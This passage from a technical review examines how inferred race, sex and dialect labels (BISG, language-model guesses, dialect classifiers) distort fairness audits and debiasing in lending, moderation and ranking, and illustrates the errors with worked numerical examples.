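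Baines and Courchane's result seems to be an exception to this pattern, because they found an overestimate when using probabilities instead of definite labels. It would fit if they had entered the probabilities in a regression, which estimates the slope described earlier instead of a weighted average. That slope is too steep when people with a higher predicted probability of being Black pay more than others in their own racial group.

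The benchmarks also differ. Labels based on photographs reflect how a lender might perceive an applicant's race, while mortgage data usually contain the race the applicant reported. This difference probably explains little of the disagreement, because the photograph labels had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported race in a separate set of government-backed pandemic loans.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may have learned to satisfy regulators who use BISG by approving non-Black applicants whom it labels Black. They base this on the finding that lenders approved these applicants more often than Black applicants without the label. But lenders who had never heard of BISG would produce the same pattern if they approved non-Black applicants more often in general.

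The errors also varied by lender. In the pandemic data, online lenders were 64 percentage points more likely than small banks to have a larger share of Black borrowers than BISG estimated. A regulator who used BISG to decide which lender to investigate could therefore pick the wrong one, even if the average error across all lenders was small.

### Who gets the wrong label

Argyle and Barber (2024) showed that BISG's mistakes are concentrated among better-off people. BISG was most likely to label members of racial minorities as White if they lived in wealthy, educated and politically active neighborhoods. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, repeated the test for income with North Carolina voters. BISG mislabeled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. On average, the error rate rose by 3.7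 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of median household income.

Education has a similar effect. Greenwald and colleagues looked at pandemic borrowers who were identified as Black by BISG, a photograph, or both. Those with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely to be Black people whom BISG missed, and 10 percentage points less likely to be non-Black people whom it labeled Black.

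Given these findings, BISG's errors are unlikely to be independent of the outcome in any audit of loans, insurance or anything else related to wealth. If a higher income makes approval more likely, the Black applicants whom BISG fails to identify as Black will usually have a higher approval rate than those it identifies.

Argyle and Barber's remedy is to combine BISG's output with 16 political and socioeconomic variables in a second model. This should reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors may still be related to income, even with more information about it. For example, a model that learns to associate poverty with being Black could misclassify rich Black applicants.

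### When the direction is right

A wrong estimate of a gap's size may still be useful if it shows which group is worse off. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared inferred race with self-reports from Uber users who had agreed to share them for research. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that inferred race reliably recovered the direction of gaps. That supports using inferred labels to decide where to investigate, but not to calculate how much anyone is owed. Users who agreed to share their race may differ from those who didn't.

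Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez got a less reassuring result from 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. They measured how often borrowers in each racial group got their loan from an online lender instead of a conventional one, then re-estimated the gaps between groups using race inferred by seven methods. BIFSG reversed the direction of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. BISG, BIFSG and a machine-learning method called Zest Race Predictor reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

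Both reversals they describe are between minority groups. This fits the earlier arithmetic for several groups, since mislabeled members of a third group, here often the White majority, can distort the comparison. An auditor who compares each minority group with White borrowers may still get the direction right, but has less reason to trust a finding about which minority group fares worst.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

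If prediction errors cause the problem, a more accurate predictor should help. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a US census dataset. Their target model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its true positive rates for men and women differed by 11.5 percentage points. They then trained seven predictors to guess each person's sex from the other data, and measured the gap again using each predictor's labels.

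| Predictor of sex | Accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.4% | 14.5 points |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.4% | 13.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

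The least accurate predictor came closest to the true gap. The support vector machine was more accurate than four of the others, but its estimate was nearly twice the true gap. Errors that are independent of the outcome can only shrink the estimated gap between two groups, so the six overestimates also indicate that these errors were related to the outcome. This is unsurprising because the predictors used information such as marital status and occupation to predict sex, and that information also helps to predict income.

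Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a mistake's effect on the measured gap depends on who is mislabeled and what happened to them. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, a predictor with 90% accuracy and outcome-independent errors gave a gap of 14.1 points when the true gap was 20. Suppose the site switches to a predictor based on the wording of posts. It correctly labels 1,600 of the 2,000 A users and mislabels only 300 B users as A, which raises accuracy to 93%. But the moderation model's flags also depend on that wording. The model flags 36% of the correctly labeled A users and 6% of the mislabeled ones, along with 40% of the B users labeled A and 8.8% of the other B users. The measured gap is now 27.9 points, which is further from the true gap than the earlier estimate was.

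Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found the same mismatch with real loans. BIFSG classified borrowers most accurately overall, but it gave the least accurate estimates of the seven methods for two of the six gaps between groups, and it overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%. NamePrism, which was built to guess nationality from names, estimated that 3% of the borrowers were Black when 24% were. Yet it gave the most accurate estimates of the gaps between Black and Hispanic borrowers and between Black and Asian borrowers. With errors that large, this was probably luck, and an auditor could not rely on it.

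BIRDiE, which estimates gaps without labeling anyone, ranked first for the gap between Black and White borrowers and second for the other two gaps that did not involve Asian borrowers. It ranked fourth for the three gaps that involved Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute the lower rankings to the variety of national origins within the Asian category. McCartan and colleagues, who developed BIRDiE, had already pointed out this weakness.

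A highly accurate classifier can still produce a poor estimate, even when the estimate involves no outcome. Teo and colleagues' face classifier was about 97% accurate, but its estimate of the share of women was off by 5%.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that an uneven split of outcome-independent errors between groups can help, because it can leave one group's label completely reliable. In the earlier example with two groups of 5,000, the predictor that mislabels only A members gives exactly the right rate for A and a wrong rate for B, while an even split makes both rates wrong. The gaps measured under the two splits differed by less than a point, so the advantage would easily disappear if the errors followed the outcome.

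### The need for some joint labels

A more accurate attribute predictor is not enough by itself. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, without some records containing both a person's true group and the true outcome, no attribute predictor can guarantee a useful estimate of the gap in true positive rates. The exception is when the target model is already as accurate as possible.

They compare two populations that an auditor could not tell apart, as Ghazimatin and colleagues do for rankings. Suppose 100 people deserve a loan and the lender's model approves 50 of them. In one population, half of the approved applicants and half of the rejected ones are in group A and the rest are in group B, so the true gap in approval rates is zero. In the other, all the approved applicants are in A and all the rejected ones are in B, so the gap is 100 points. The names, addresses, decisions and repayment records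 are the same in both populations, so any predictor that uses only these gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be off by 50 points or more for at least one of them.

Joint labels also help an auditor decide whether to correct a measured gap. Awasthi and colleagues tried the confusion-matrix correction on 2,883 English and German footballers, using names to predict nationality with 75% accuracy. The target model used age and skill rating to predict which players earned above-median wages. Once a player's nationality is known, his name should add little information about his age or skill rating, and a statistical check supported this. The true gap averaged 14 points, and uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 8.3 points. Correcting them with error rates estimated from 100 players whose nationality and wages were both known reduced the average error to 5.4 points.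 Comparing the two groups directly within those 100 players gave an error of 8.4 points.

On the census data, where the prediction errors followed the outcome, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Both were closer to the truth than a direct comparison using only the people with joint labels.

An auditor can detect this kind of dependence by measuring the predictor's error rates separately for people with and without the outcome. In the earlier version of the 10,000-user example where people labeled A get more flags, the measured gap was 22.5 points. The predictor misses 30% of all A users but only 16% of the A users who were flagged. It wrongly labels 5% of all B users as A, but 10% of those who were flagged. These differences show that the errors follow the outcome, and they also make a correction possible. There are 1,400 flagged users, and 584 of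 them have the label A. If x of the flagged users are truly in A, then

0.84 × x + 0.10 × (1,400 − x) = 584

The solution is 600 flagged A users out of 2,000, or 30%. The other 800 flagged users are in B, so B's rate is 10% and the gap is 20 points, which is correct. Awasthi and colleagues derive a similar formula for true positive rates. They also found that an auditor could use fewer labels by first collecting them for the people whose group the predictor was least sure about, but they have not proved that this always works.

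### Language models as attribute predictors

Dasanaike gave six large language models the full names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups, and compared the models' guesses with the voters' self-reports. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 83.8% of the voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG using surname and county. The largest gains were for Black and Asian voters.

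| Voters correctly identified | Gemini 3 Flash | BISG |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 48.5% |

Half of Gemini's overall advantage came from first names, which this version of BISG did not use. When Gemini, like BISG, got only the surname and county, its accuracy was 76.0%. A fairer comparison would have included BIFSG and the small census areas that BISG normally uses. The equal group sizes also make BISG look worse than it would in the general population, because it is best at identifying White people. In a sample of 1,000 local officials from a dataset that is about 65% White, Gemini scored 90.4% and BISG 84.5%.

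The choice of language model mattered as much as the choice of method. The weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 62.3% in Florida and identified only 43% of Black voters. Gemini did about as well in North Carolina as in Florida, but North Carolina's voter file is freely available online and may have been in Gemini's training data. Florida's file is less likely to have been included because people must request it.

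Gemini also reduced the link between income and errors. Its error rate for Black voters did not rise significantly with neighborhood income, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06). For Hispanic voters, both Gemini and BISG had higher error rates in richer areas.

This is good evidence that a language model can find many Black voters whom BISG misses. But Dasanaike did not compare an outcome between groups, so it is unclear whether a gap measured with these labels would be closer to the truth. A model that relies less on neighborhoods could still make mistakes related to income if it relies more on first names, since distinctively Black names are related to social class. Greenwald and colleagues saw signs of this when they added first names to BISG. The new labels predicted loan approval better, mainly because the non-Black applicants wrongly labeled Black now had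 lower approval rates, rather than because the labels identified Black applicants more accurately.

Adding more information to the prompt can create the same problem. In a test on 300 Florida voters, including party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%. Dasanaike warns against doing this when studying political behavior. The model would tend to find Black Democrats and miss Black Republicans, so any racial gap in an outcome related to party would look too large.

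### One model for both labels

Companies and researchers also use language models to label texts, for example to label posts as toxic or non-toxic. If the same model also guesses the author's group, one feature of the text can affect both labels.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short biographies that were identical except for the person's name. Across 39 questions and more than four million answers, names shifted the judgments consistently, but mostly by small amounts. Eighteen of the models described people with Black names as aggressive more often than people with White names, but the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points. The largest average penalty Törnberg reports for Black names was 6 points, on self-discipline. Some shifts went the other way, and all 19 models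 rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable.

Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote 20 messages in both AAE and standard English with the same meaning. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 points on average, and all 19 labeled them angry more often. In a separate set of 15 self-introductions, the AAE versions were 77 points less likely to be labeled professional in tone.

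The moderation company could get the wrong result if it used one of these models for its audit. Suppose Black and White users have each written 1,000 harmless posts, and half of the posts by Black users are in AAE. The moderation model flags 30% of the AAE posts and 10% of all other posts, so the true false positive rates are 20% for Black users and 10% for White users, a gap of 10 points. The language model labels every AAE post as written by a Black user and every other post as written by a White user. If people had already decided which posts were harmless, the company would measure a gap of 20 points using these group labels.

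But now the language model also decides which posts are harmless. It wrongly calls 50 of the 500 AAE posts toxic. The moderation model flagged all 50 of these, because the same words mislead both models. Those 50 posts are excluded from the false positive rate. The moderation model flagged 100 of the remaining 450 AAE posts, or 22.2%, and the measured gap is 12.2 points. That is close to the true gap, but only because the two kinds of error happen to offset each other. If the language model had wrongly called 100 flagged AAE posts toxic, the measured gap would be 2.5 points.

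Using a different language model for each task may not help much, because the models in Törnberg's tests came from nine organizations and mostly shared the same biases. Törnberg also doubts that comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones would reveal these biases. A company can hide writers' names from the model that judges their posts, but hiding their dialect would require changing the posts themselves.

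## Does debiasing on inferred labels help the people it is meant for?

The camps also disagree about whether debiasing with inferred labels makes the target model fairer. A company can train a model with inferred labels, shrink the gap it measures with those labels, and still not know whether members of the true group fare any better. To find out, someone has to evaluate the finished model using self-reported labels or another independent source. Toxic-language detection is a hard test case because the group labels come from a dialect model and annotators often misjudge the dialect the classifier is supposed to treat fairly.

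### How researchers found the bias

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators of several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets with features of African American English (AAE) as toxic. Models trained on these datasets learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. The dialect labels came from a model by Blodgett and colleagues, but the paper also tested tweets by people who identified themselves as African American and found that the models flagged those too often as well.

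Part of the bias came from the annotators, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets and compared their predictions for tweets inferred to be in African American English (AAE) or Standard American English. The classifiers from all five datasets labeled AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English tweets.

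Inferred dialect was therefore good enough to reveal a problem, and the self-reports supported the same conclusion. It is harder to use inferred dialect to fix the problem or to check that a fix has worked.

### AAE tweets and tweets by Black authors

Zhou and colleagues tried several debiasing methods on a toxicity classifier. They scored each method on tweets inferred to be in African American English (AAE) and on tweets by the survey participants who had reported their race.

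The most successful filtering method kept only the third of the training tweets that a classifier had found hardest to learn. It dropped the easier ones because a classifier can often get them right by a shortcut, such as calling every tweet with a swear word toxic. The filter cut the false positive rate on inferred-AAE tweets from 16.8% to 13.7%, but the gap in flagging between self-identified Black and White authors fell only from 5.37 to 5.31 percentage points. Training on a random third of the data reduced that gap more, to 4.96 points.

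A company without self-reported labels would have seen only the improvement on inferred-AAE tweets and concluded that it had removed almost a fifth of the false positives. The filter didn't use dialect labels, so this result is mainly a warning about evaluation. But Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the debiasing methods they tested in general, including the one that used the dialect model's probabilities.

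Part of the discrepancy arises because only some tweets by Black authors score as AAE. If a fifth of them do, and the classifier's flagging rate falls by 3.1 points for those tweets and stays the same for the rest, the rate for all the authors' tweets falls by only 0.6 points. A method can therefore work as designed for AAE and barely change how a model treats Black users as a group. But the observed gap shrank by only 0.06 points, a tenth of the 0.6 points in this example.

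The two scores also come from different kinds of tweets. The annotated dataset came from searches for hateful phrases, while the survey participants' tweets are ordinary ones, so an improvement on one set might not carry over to the other, whichever labels are used.

Chance could also account for some of the differences, because the survey includes only 374 Black authors. If the share of an author's tweets that the classifier flags has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for 374 authors has a margin of error of about one point. Comparing two classifiers on the same authors cancels some of this noise, but 5.37, 5.31 and 4.96 may not be reliably different.

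Nobody labeled the survey participants' tweets for toxicity, so the flagging gap doesn't measure a difference in false positives, either. The comparison assumes that Black and White authors write equally toxic tweets on average. If they don't, even a perfect classifier would show some gap.

Biased toxicity labels are probably the most important explanation. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE training tweets in White-aligned English. When a tweet was labeled toxic but the classifier judged its rewrite harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and the gap between authors fell by about a third, to 3.67 points.

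This experiment supports a limited use of inferred labels. The dialect labels helped the researchers find suspect annotations, and correcting those annotations helped people who identified themselves as Black. But it is a single proof of concept, and machine translation can remove an insult along with the dialect.

### When almost every AAE post is toxic

Real toxicity datasets look much like the invented example above, which had only 20 harmless posts by group A. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) applied the dialect model to four Twitter datasets. Because AAE tweets were scarce, they counted a tweet as AAE if the model gave it a score of at least 0.6, rather than the usual 0.8.

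| Dataset | Inferred-AAE tweets | Labeled toxic | Other tweets labeled toxic | Harmless inferred-AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase tweets (2017) | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | about 100 |
| Founta (2018) | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | about 200 |
| Golbeck | 92 | 50% | 24% | about 46 |
| Combined | 6,205 | 94% | 36% | about 370 |

The combined dataset also includes toxic tweets from a fourth source. The Hatebase tweets are the most extreme because they were selected for containing phrases from Hatebase, an online list of hateful terms. Zhou and colleagues used the Founta dataset.

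Only the harmless tweets in the last column that were set aside for testing count toward a false positive rate for AAE. Halevy and colleagues had about 13 of these in the Hatebase test set and 17 in the Founta test set. On the Founta data, averaged over ten training runs, a standard classifier wrongly flagged 22.9% of them and the researchers' own system flagged 18.3%, a difference of less than one tweet.

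The skew also affects what a debiasing method learns. Reweighting makes each combination of dialect and toxicity label count as much as it would if the two were unrelated. In the combined dataset, about 61% of all tweets are harmless but only 6% of inferred-AAE tweets are, so each harmless AAE tweet gets a weight of 61 ÷ 6, or about ten. Each toxic AAE tweet gets a weight of about 0.4. *Preferential sampling* aims for the same balance by duplicating or dropping the examples that are hardest for the classifier to label. Ball-Burack and colleagues adapted it to harmful tweets in *Differential Tweetment* (2021).

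After reweighting, about 370 tweets carry as much weight as 3,800 ordinary ones. The classifier learns about harmless AAE mostly from these tweets, so it also picks up anything unusual about harmless tweets that turn up in searches for abuse. Reweighting also magnifies errors in the dialect labels. If 100 of the 370 tweets are not really in AAE, they still get ten times the normal weight, but the classifier learns nothing about AAE from them.

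Reweighting does not change the toxicity labels. Suppose a quarter of the 5,830 inferred-AAE tweets labeled toxic are actually harmless. The dataset then contains about 1,830 harmless AAE tweets, but only 370 are labeled harmless. A classifier that reproduced every annotation would wrongly flag 80% of the harmless AAE tweets, yet its measured false positive rate would be zero whether the group labels were inferred or true.

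Halevy and colleagues found some direct evidence of annotation mistakes. In one run, their system disagreed with the annotators on 17 test tweets inferred to be in African American English. The researchers read these tweets and judged that the annotators had been wrong about six.

The same 17 tweets show how a wrong dialect label can do harm. The system is meant to protect Black users from wrongful flagging. If a general classifier flags a tweet and the dialect model identifies it as AAE, a specialized classifier trained on AAE makes the final decision. Three of the 17 were toxic tweets that the dialect model had wrongly identified as AAE. Two of these attacked Black people. The general classifier had flagged both, but the specialized one let them through, exposing Black users to abuse.

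### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Another approach, adversarial training, is meant to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a model with three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. The adversary was trained on labels from the dialect model, with a cut-off of 0.8.

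Training alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary gets better at recognizing AAE. In the other, the encoder and classifier adjust to minimize

α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × adversary loss against a target of 0.5

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in AAE, meaning it can no longer predict the dialect from the numbers. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gave 95% of the weight to hiding the dialect.

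They trained one model on the Founta data and another on the Hatebase tweets. They tested each on inferred-AAE tweets from the same dataset and on 20,000 tweets from users whom the dialect model had linked to AAE. Nobody had annotated the 20,000 tweets for toxicity, so the researchers treated them all as harmless. This is reasonable because only about 2% contained any of 20 hateful terms, compared with about 20% in the toxicity datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmless tweets that each model labeled abusive or offensive.

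| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, inferred AAE | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 20,000 tweets by AAE-linked users | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Hatebase | Hatebase, inferred AAE | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Hatebase | 20,000 tweets by AAE-linked users | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Adversarial training helped with the Founta data, though it lowered accuracy by about one point. It failed with the Hatebase data, where the share of non-toxic tweets in inferred African American English (AAE) that were wrongly flagged as toxic rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labeled 97% of the inferred-AAE tweets in the Hatebase test set toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set. That left only 49 non-toxic tweets, so the rise amounts to about two tweets.

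The small test set can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Hatebase tweets also showed no improvement on the 20,000 others. The training data are a more likely reason. When nearly every AAE tweet is labeled toxic, dialect predicts the label very well, and a classifier that stops using it will fit the labels less well. The two terms in the formula then conflict. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset, and longer training sharply reduced the toxicity classifier's accuracy.

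All four rows of the table also depend on the same dialect model, which supplied the labels the adversary was trained to predict and selected the test tweets. They therefore can't show whether debiasing helped Black users whose writing the model misses. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) accordingly prefers dialect labels from human annotators, or bias measures that need no true labels, to labels from a dialect model.

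### Missing real abuse

A classifier can also have a low false positive rate because it flags very little. Halevy and colleagues tested MinDiff, a training method that penalizes a classifier when its scores differ between dialects. On the Founta data, the classifier trained with MinDiff wrongly flagged only 8.2% of harmless inferred-AAE tweets, the lowest rate of any method they tried. But it also missed 53% of the toxic ones, while the standard classifier missed almost none. The results varied enormously between runs, so the classifier probably flagged very little in about half of them.

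Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe the same trap in newer moderation systems. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, using harmful messages paired with harmless ones that look similar. Two of the systems were current guard models, which screen what people write to a language model and what it writes back. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless messages less well than a native speaker did. If an auditor counts only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear to get the fairest treatment, because the system flags few messages in it, harmful or not. The researchers warn that making a system less sensitive to one dialect also leaves that dialect's speakers less protected.

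They compared languages and did not use inferred dialects. Törnberg's matched messages in AAE and standard English also avoided inferred labels. Such pairs cleanly measure how a model reacts to a dialect, since the researcher knows which version is which. They don't measure how often the model wrongly flags Black users in practice, which also depends on what those users write.

### Experiments that favor inferred labels

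The best evidence for debiasing with inferred labels comes from datasets that include each person's true group. Researchers can replace the true labels with less accurate ones during training, then use the true labels to score the results.

In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), a Georgetown University team tested six standard debiasing methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and separate decision thresholds for each group. They scored fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so a score of 1 means equal rates. Auditors often treat a score below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

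For two of their datasets, the researchers simulated the attribute predictor by flipping some of the true labels. COMPAS contained 7,214 people, divided into Black and non-Black, and the other dataset contained 30,000 credit card customers, divided by sex. The simulated labels ranged from entirely wrong to entirely right, and errors were either equally common in both groups or more common in one.

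The third dataset contained 736 US politicians who had shared their gender publicly, and the target model predicted each politician's party from tweets. Three real predictors, all neural networks, inferred gender from tweets, in some cases with emojis or images. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%, and all three were much better at identifying men than women.

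In all three datasets, labels with a balanced accuracy of about 75% were enough for every one of the six methods to improve on ordinary training. The target model's own accuracy hardly changed. These are the best scores for the politicians:

| Labels used for debiasing | Best fairness score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Inferred gender | 0.73 |
| True gender | 0.94 |

Debiasing with inferred labels produced about half the improvement that debiasing with true labels did. The researchers recommend using inferred labels whenever the predictor is at least 75% accurate.

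That advice goes further than the evidence. In the simulations, the researchers flipped labels at random within each group, so the errors were unrelated to the outcome. Theory already predicts that such errors weaken a correction without reversing it. Varying which group has more errors doesn't test the effect of errors that depend on the outcome.

The test on politicians is better because the gender predictors and the target model use the same tweets. The improvement is encouraging, but the test set contained only about 147 people, and the score of 0.73 is still below the usual threshold of 0.8. It is also unclear whether anyone benefits from equal rates of predicted party membership, since women in US politics are more often Democrats than men are.

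Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four tasks: predicting public health insurance, employment, law school admission and readmission to hospital. They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, trained the classifiers on the altered sex labels, and evaluated them using the true ones.

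Two debiasing methods designed for correct labels, one of them reweighting, did well at every noise level. So did a privacy-based method that allows for noisy labels and Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial method, which uses no group labels. Wang and colleagues' two noise-tolerant methods had poor accuracy throughout. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a developer with noisy labels may not need the more complicated algorithms.

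However, a correction that relies on the labels should fail when half of them are flipped, because they then contain no information about sex. It should also fail at 90%, when most of the labels are wrong. Several corrections did not fail, most likely because the labels contributed little to the results. For law school admission and hospital readmission, even ordinary training produced roughly equal error rates for men and women, so there was little bias to correct.

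The scoring may also hide some failures, because Ghosh and colleagues averaged the signed gaps in true and false positive rates. A model with a 10-point gap favoring women on one rate and a 10-point gap favoring men on the other would get a perfect score of zero.

### Rankings

Two years earlier, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) had reached a much less favorable conclusion about ranked lists in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. They tested an algorithm LinkedIn developed for its search results. If a group makes up a share p of all candidates, the algorithm puts at least p × k of its members, rounded down, in the top k places. For example, a group with 5% of the candidates gets at least five of the top 100 places.

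The researchers applied it to public lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. They inferred race and gender from names with three combinations of models, and from photographs with a fourth. Their benchmark for scoring the rankings was each person's stated gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in the person's photograph.

The algorithm gave every group close to its proper share of places when it used the benchmark labels, but its rankings of chess players were far less fair when it used inferred labels, and one was less fair than the original list. A name-based model had labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. These men took places reserved for Hispanic men, and the actual Hispanic men got less than their share and less than they had in the original list.

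Among the founders, another model labeled three highly ranked Black men as White or Asian. The algorithm therefore undercounted the Black men near the top and moved two low-ranked Black men up, which left Black men overrepresented. The equestrian rankings came closest to the ideal overall, but the re-ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they had not had in the original list. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson advise developers not to use inferred labels in fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

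Differences in method help reconcile the two studies' conclusions. Reweighting uses the labels of thousands of people to train a model, so many random errors average out. A ranking uses each person's label to decide that person's position, and a small group has so few places that a handful of mislabeled people can fill them. The studies also tested different kinds of error, with the classification study flipping labels at random and the ranking study using the mistakes of real predictors.

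The Georgetown results fit this explanation. Separate thresholds for each group, which also need a label for every person the model judges, were among the methods most sensitive to label errors. Meta's housing ads are compatible with it too, because Meta's system doesn't use a viewer's own label to adjust a bid. In the outside check, Black users got nearly their full share of views even though Meta relies on estimated race for both the intervention and the compliance test.

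### Fair to the inferred group, unfair to the true one

Debiasing on inferred labels can fail even with a large dataset and the best possible attribute predictor. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* with a small example, which works as follows for a lender.

Groups A and B are equally large, and the lender scores each applicant between 0 and 1. Among A applicants, 80% have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% score between 0.75 and 1. Among B applicants, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The lender labels each applicant with the more probable group given their score, so those at or below 0.5 are labeled A and everyone else B. These labels are right for 80% of A applicants and all B applicants, or 90% overall, which is the best any predictor can do from the score alone.

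To treat the groups equally, the lender adds 0.3 to the score of everyone labeled A and subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone labeled B. The adjusted scores in both inferred groups now run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so any cut-off approves the same share of each. These are the approval rates if the lender approves everyone above 0.55:

| Score | Labeled A | Labeled B | Truly A | Truly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
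| Original | 0% | 90% | 20% | 88% |
| Adjusted | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 20 points. The labeling errors are correlated with approval, because the A applicants with the wrong label all have high scores. The lender approves all of them, compared with half of the A applicants it labels correctly.

The correction still reduced the true gap, which had been 68 points in favor of B. But the gap now favors A, and a lender with only inferred labels would have no reason to look further.

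Using the probabilities instead of the labels would have revealed the problem. Applicants with an original score above 0.75 each have a one-in-three chance of being in A. The weighted estimator counts each of them as one-third of an A applicant and two-thirds of a B applicant, and gives the correct approval rates of 60% and 40%. As described earlier, the estimator is exact in this case because the lender uses only information that the attribute predictor also has.

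Generali Lince and colleagues give another example, in which a lender designs its correction with true labels but has only inferred labels when people apply. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B. With true labels, the correction would approve half of each group at a cut-off of 0.625. When it uses each applicant's most probable group instead, it approves 25% of A and 50% of B. Without any correction, the same cut-off would approve 37.5% of A and 75% of B. A applicants are half as likely as B applicants to get a loan in both cases, so the correction lowers approvals for both groups without improving A's relative chances.

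Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern's guarantee for equalized odds is no help here, because it requires each new applicant's true group.

To avoid these failures, Generali Lince and colleagues build the correction from group probabilities instead of definite labels. For each person, their method calculates

Δ = P(A | features) ÷ share of A − P(B | features) ÷ share of B

Δ is positive for people who resemble group A more than the average person does, and negative for people who resemble group B more than average. Approval rates in the true groups are equal exactly when Δ averages zero over everyone the lender approves. A developer can check this without assigning anyone to a group, but the probabilities of group membership must be accurate for the people who apply, and estimating them requires a dataset that records people's true groups.
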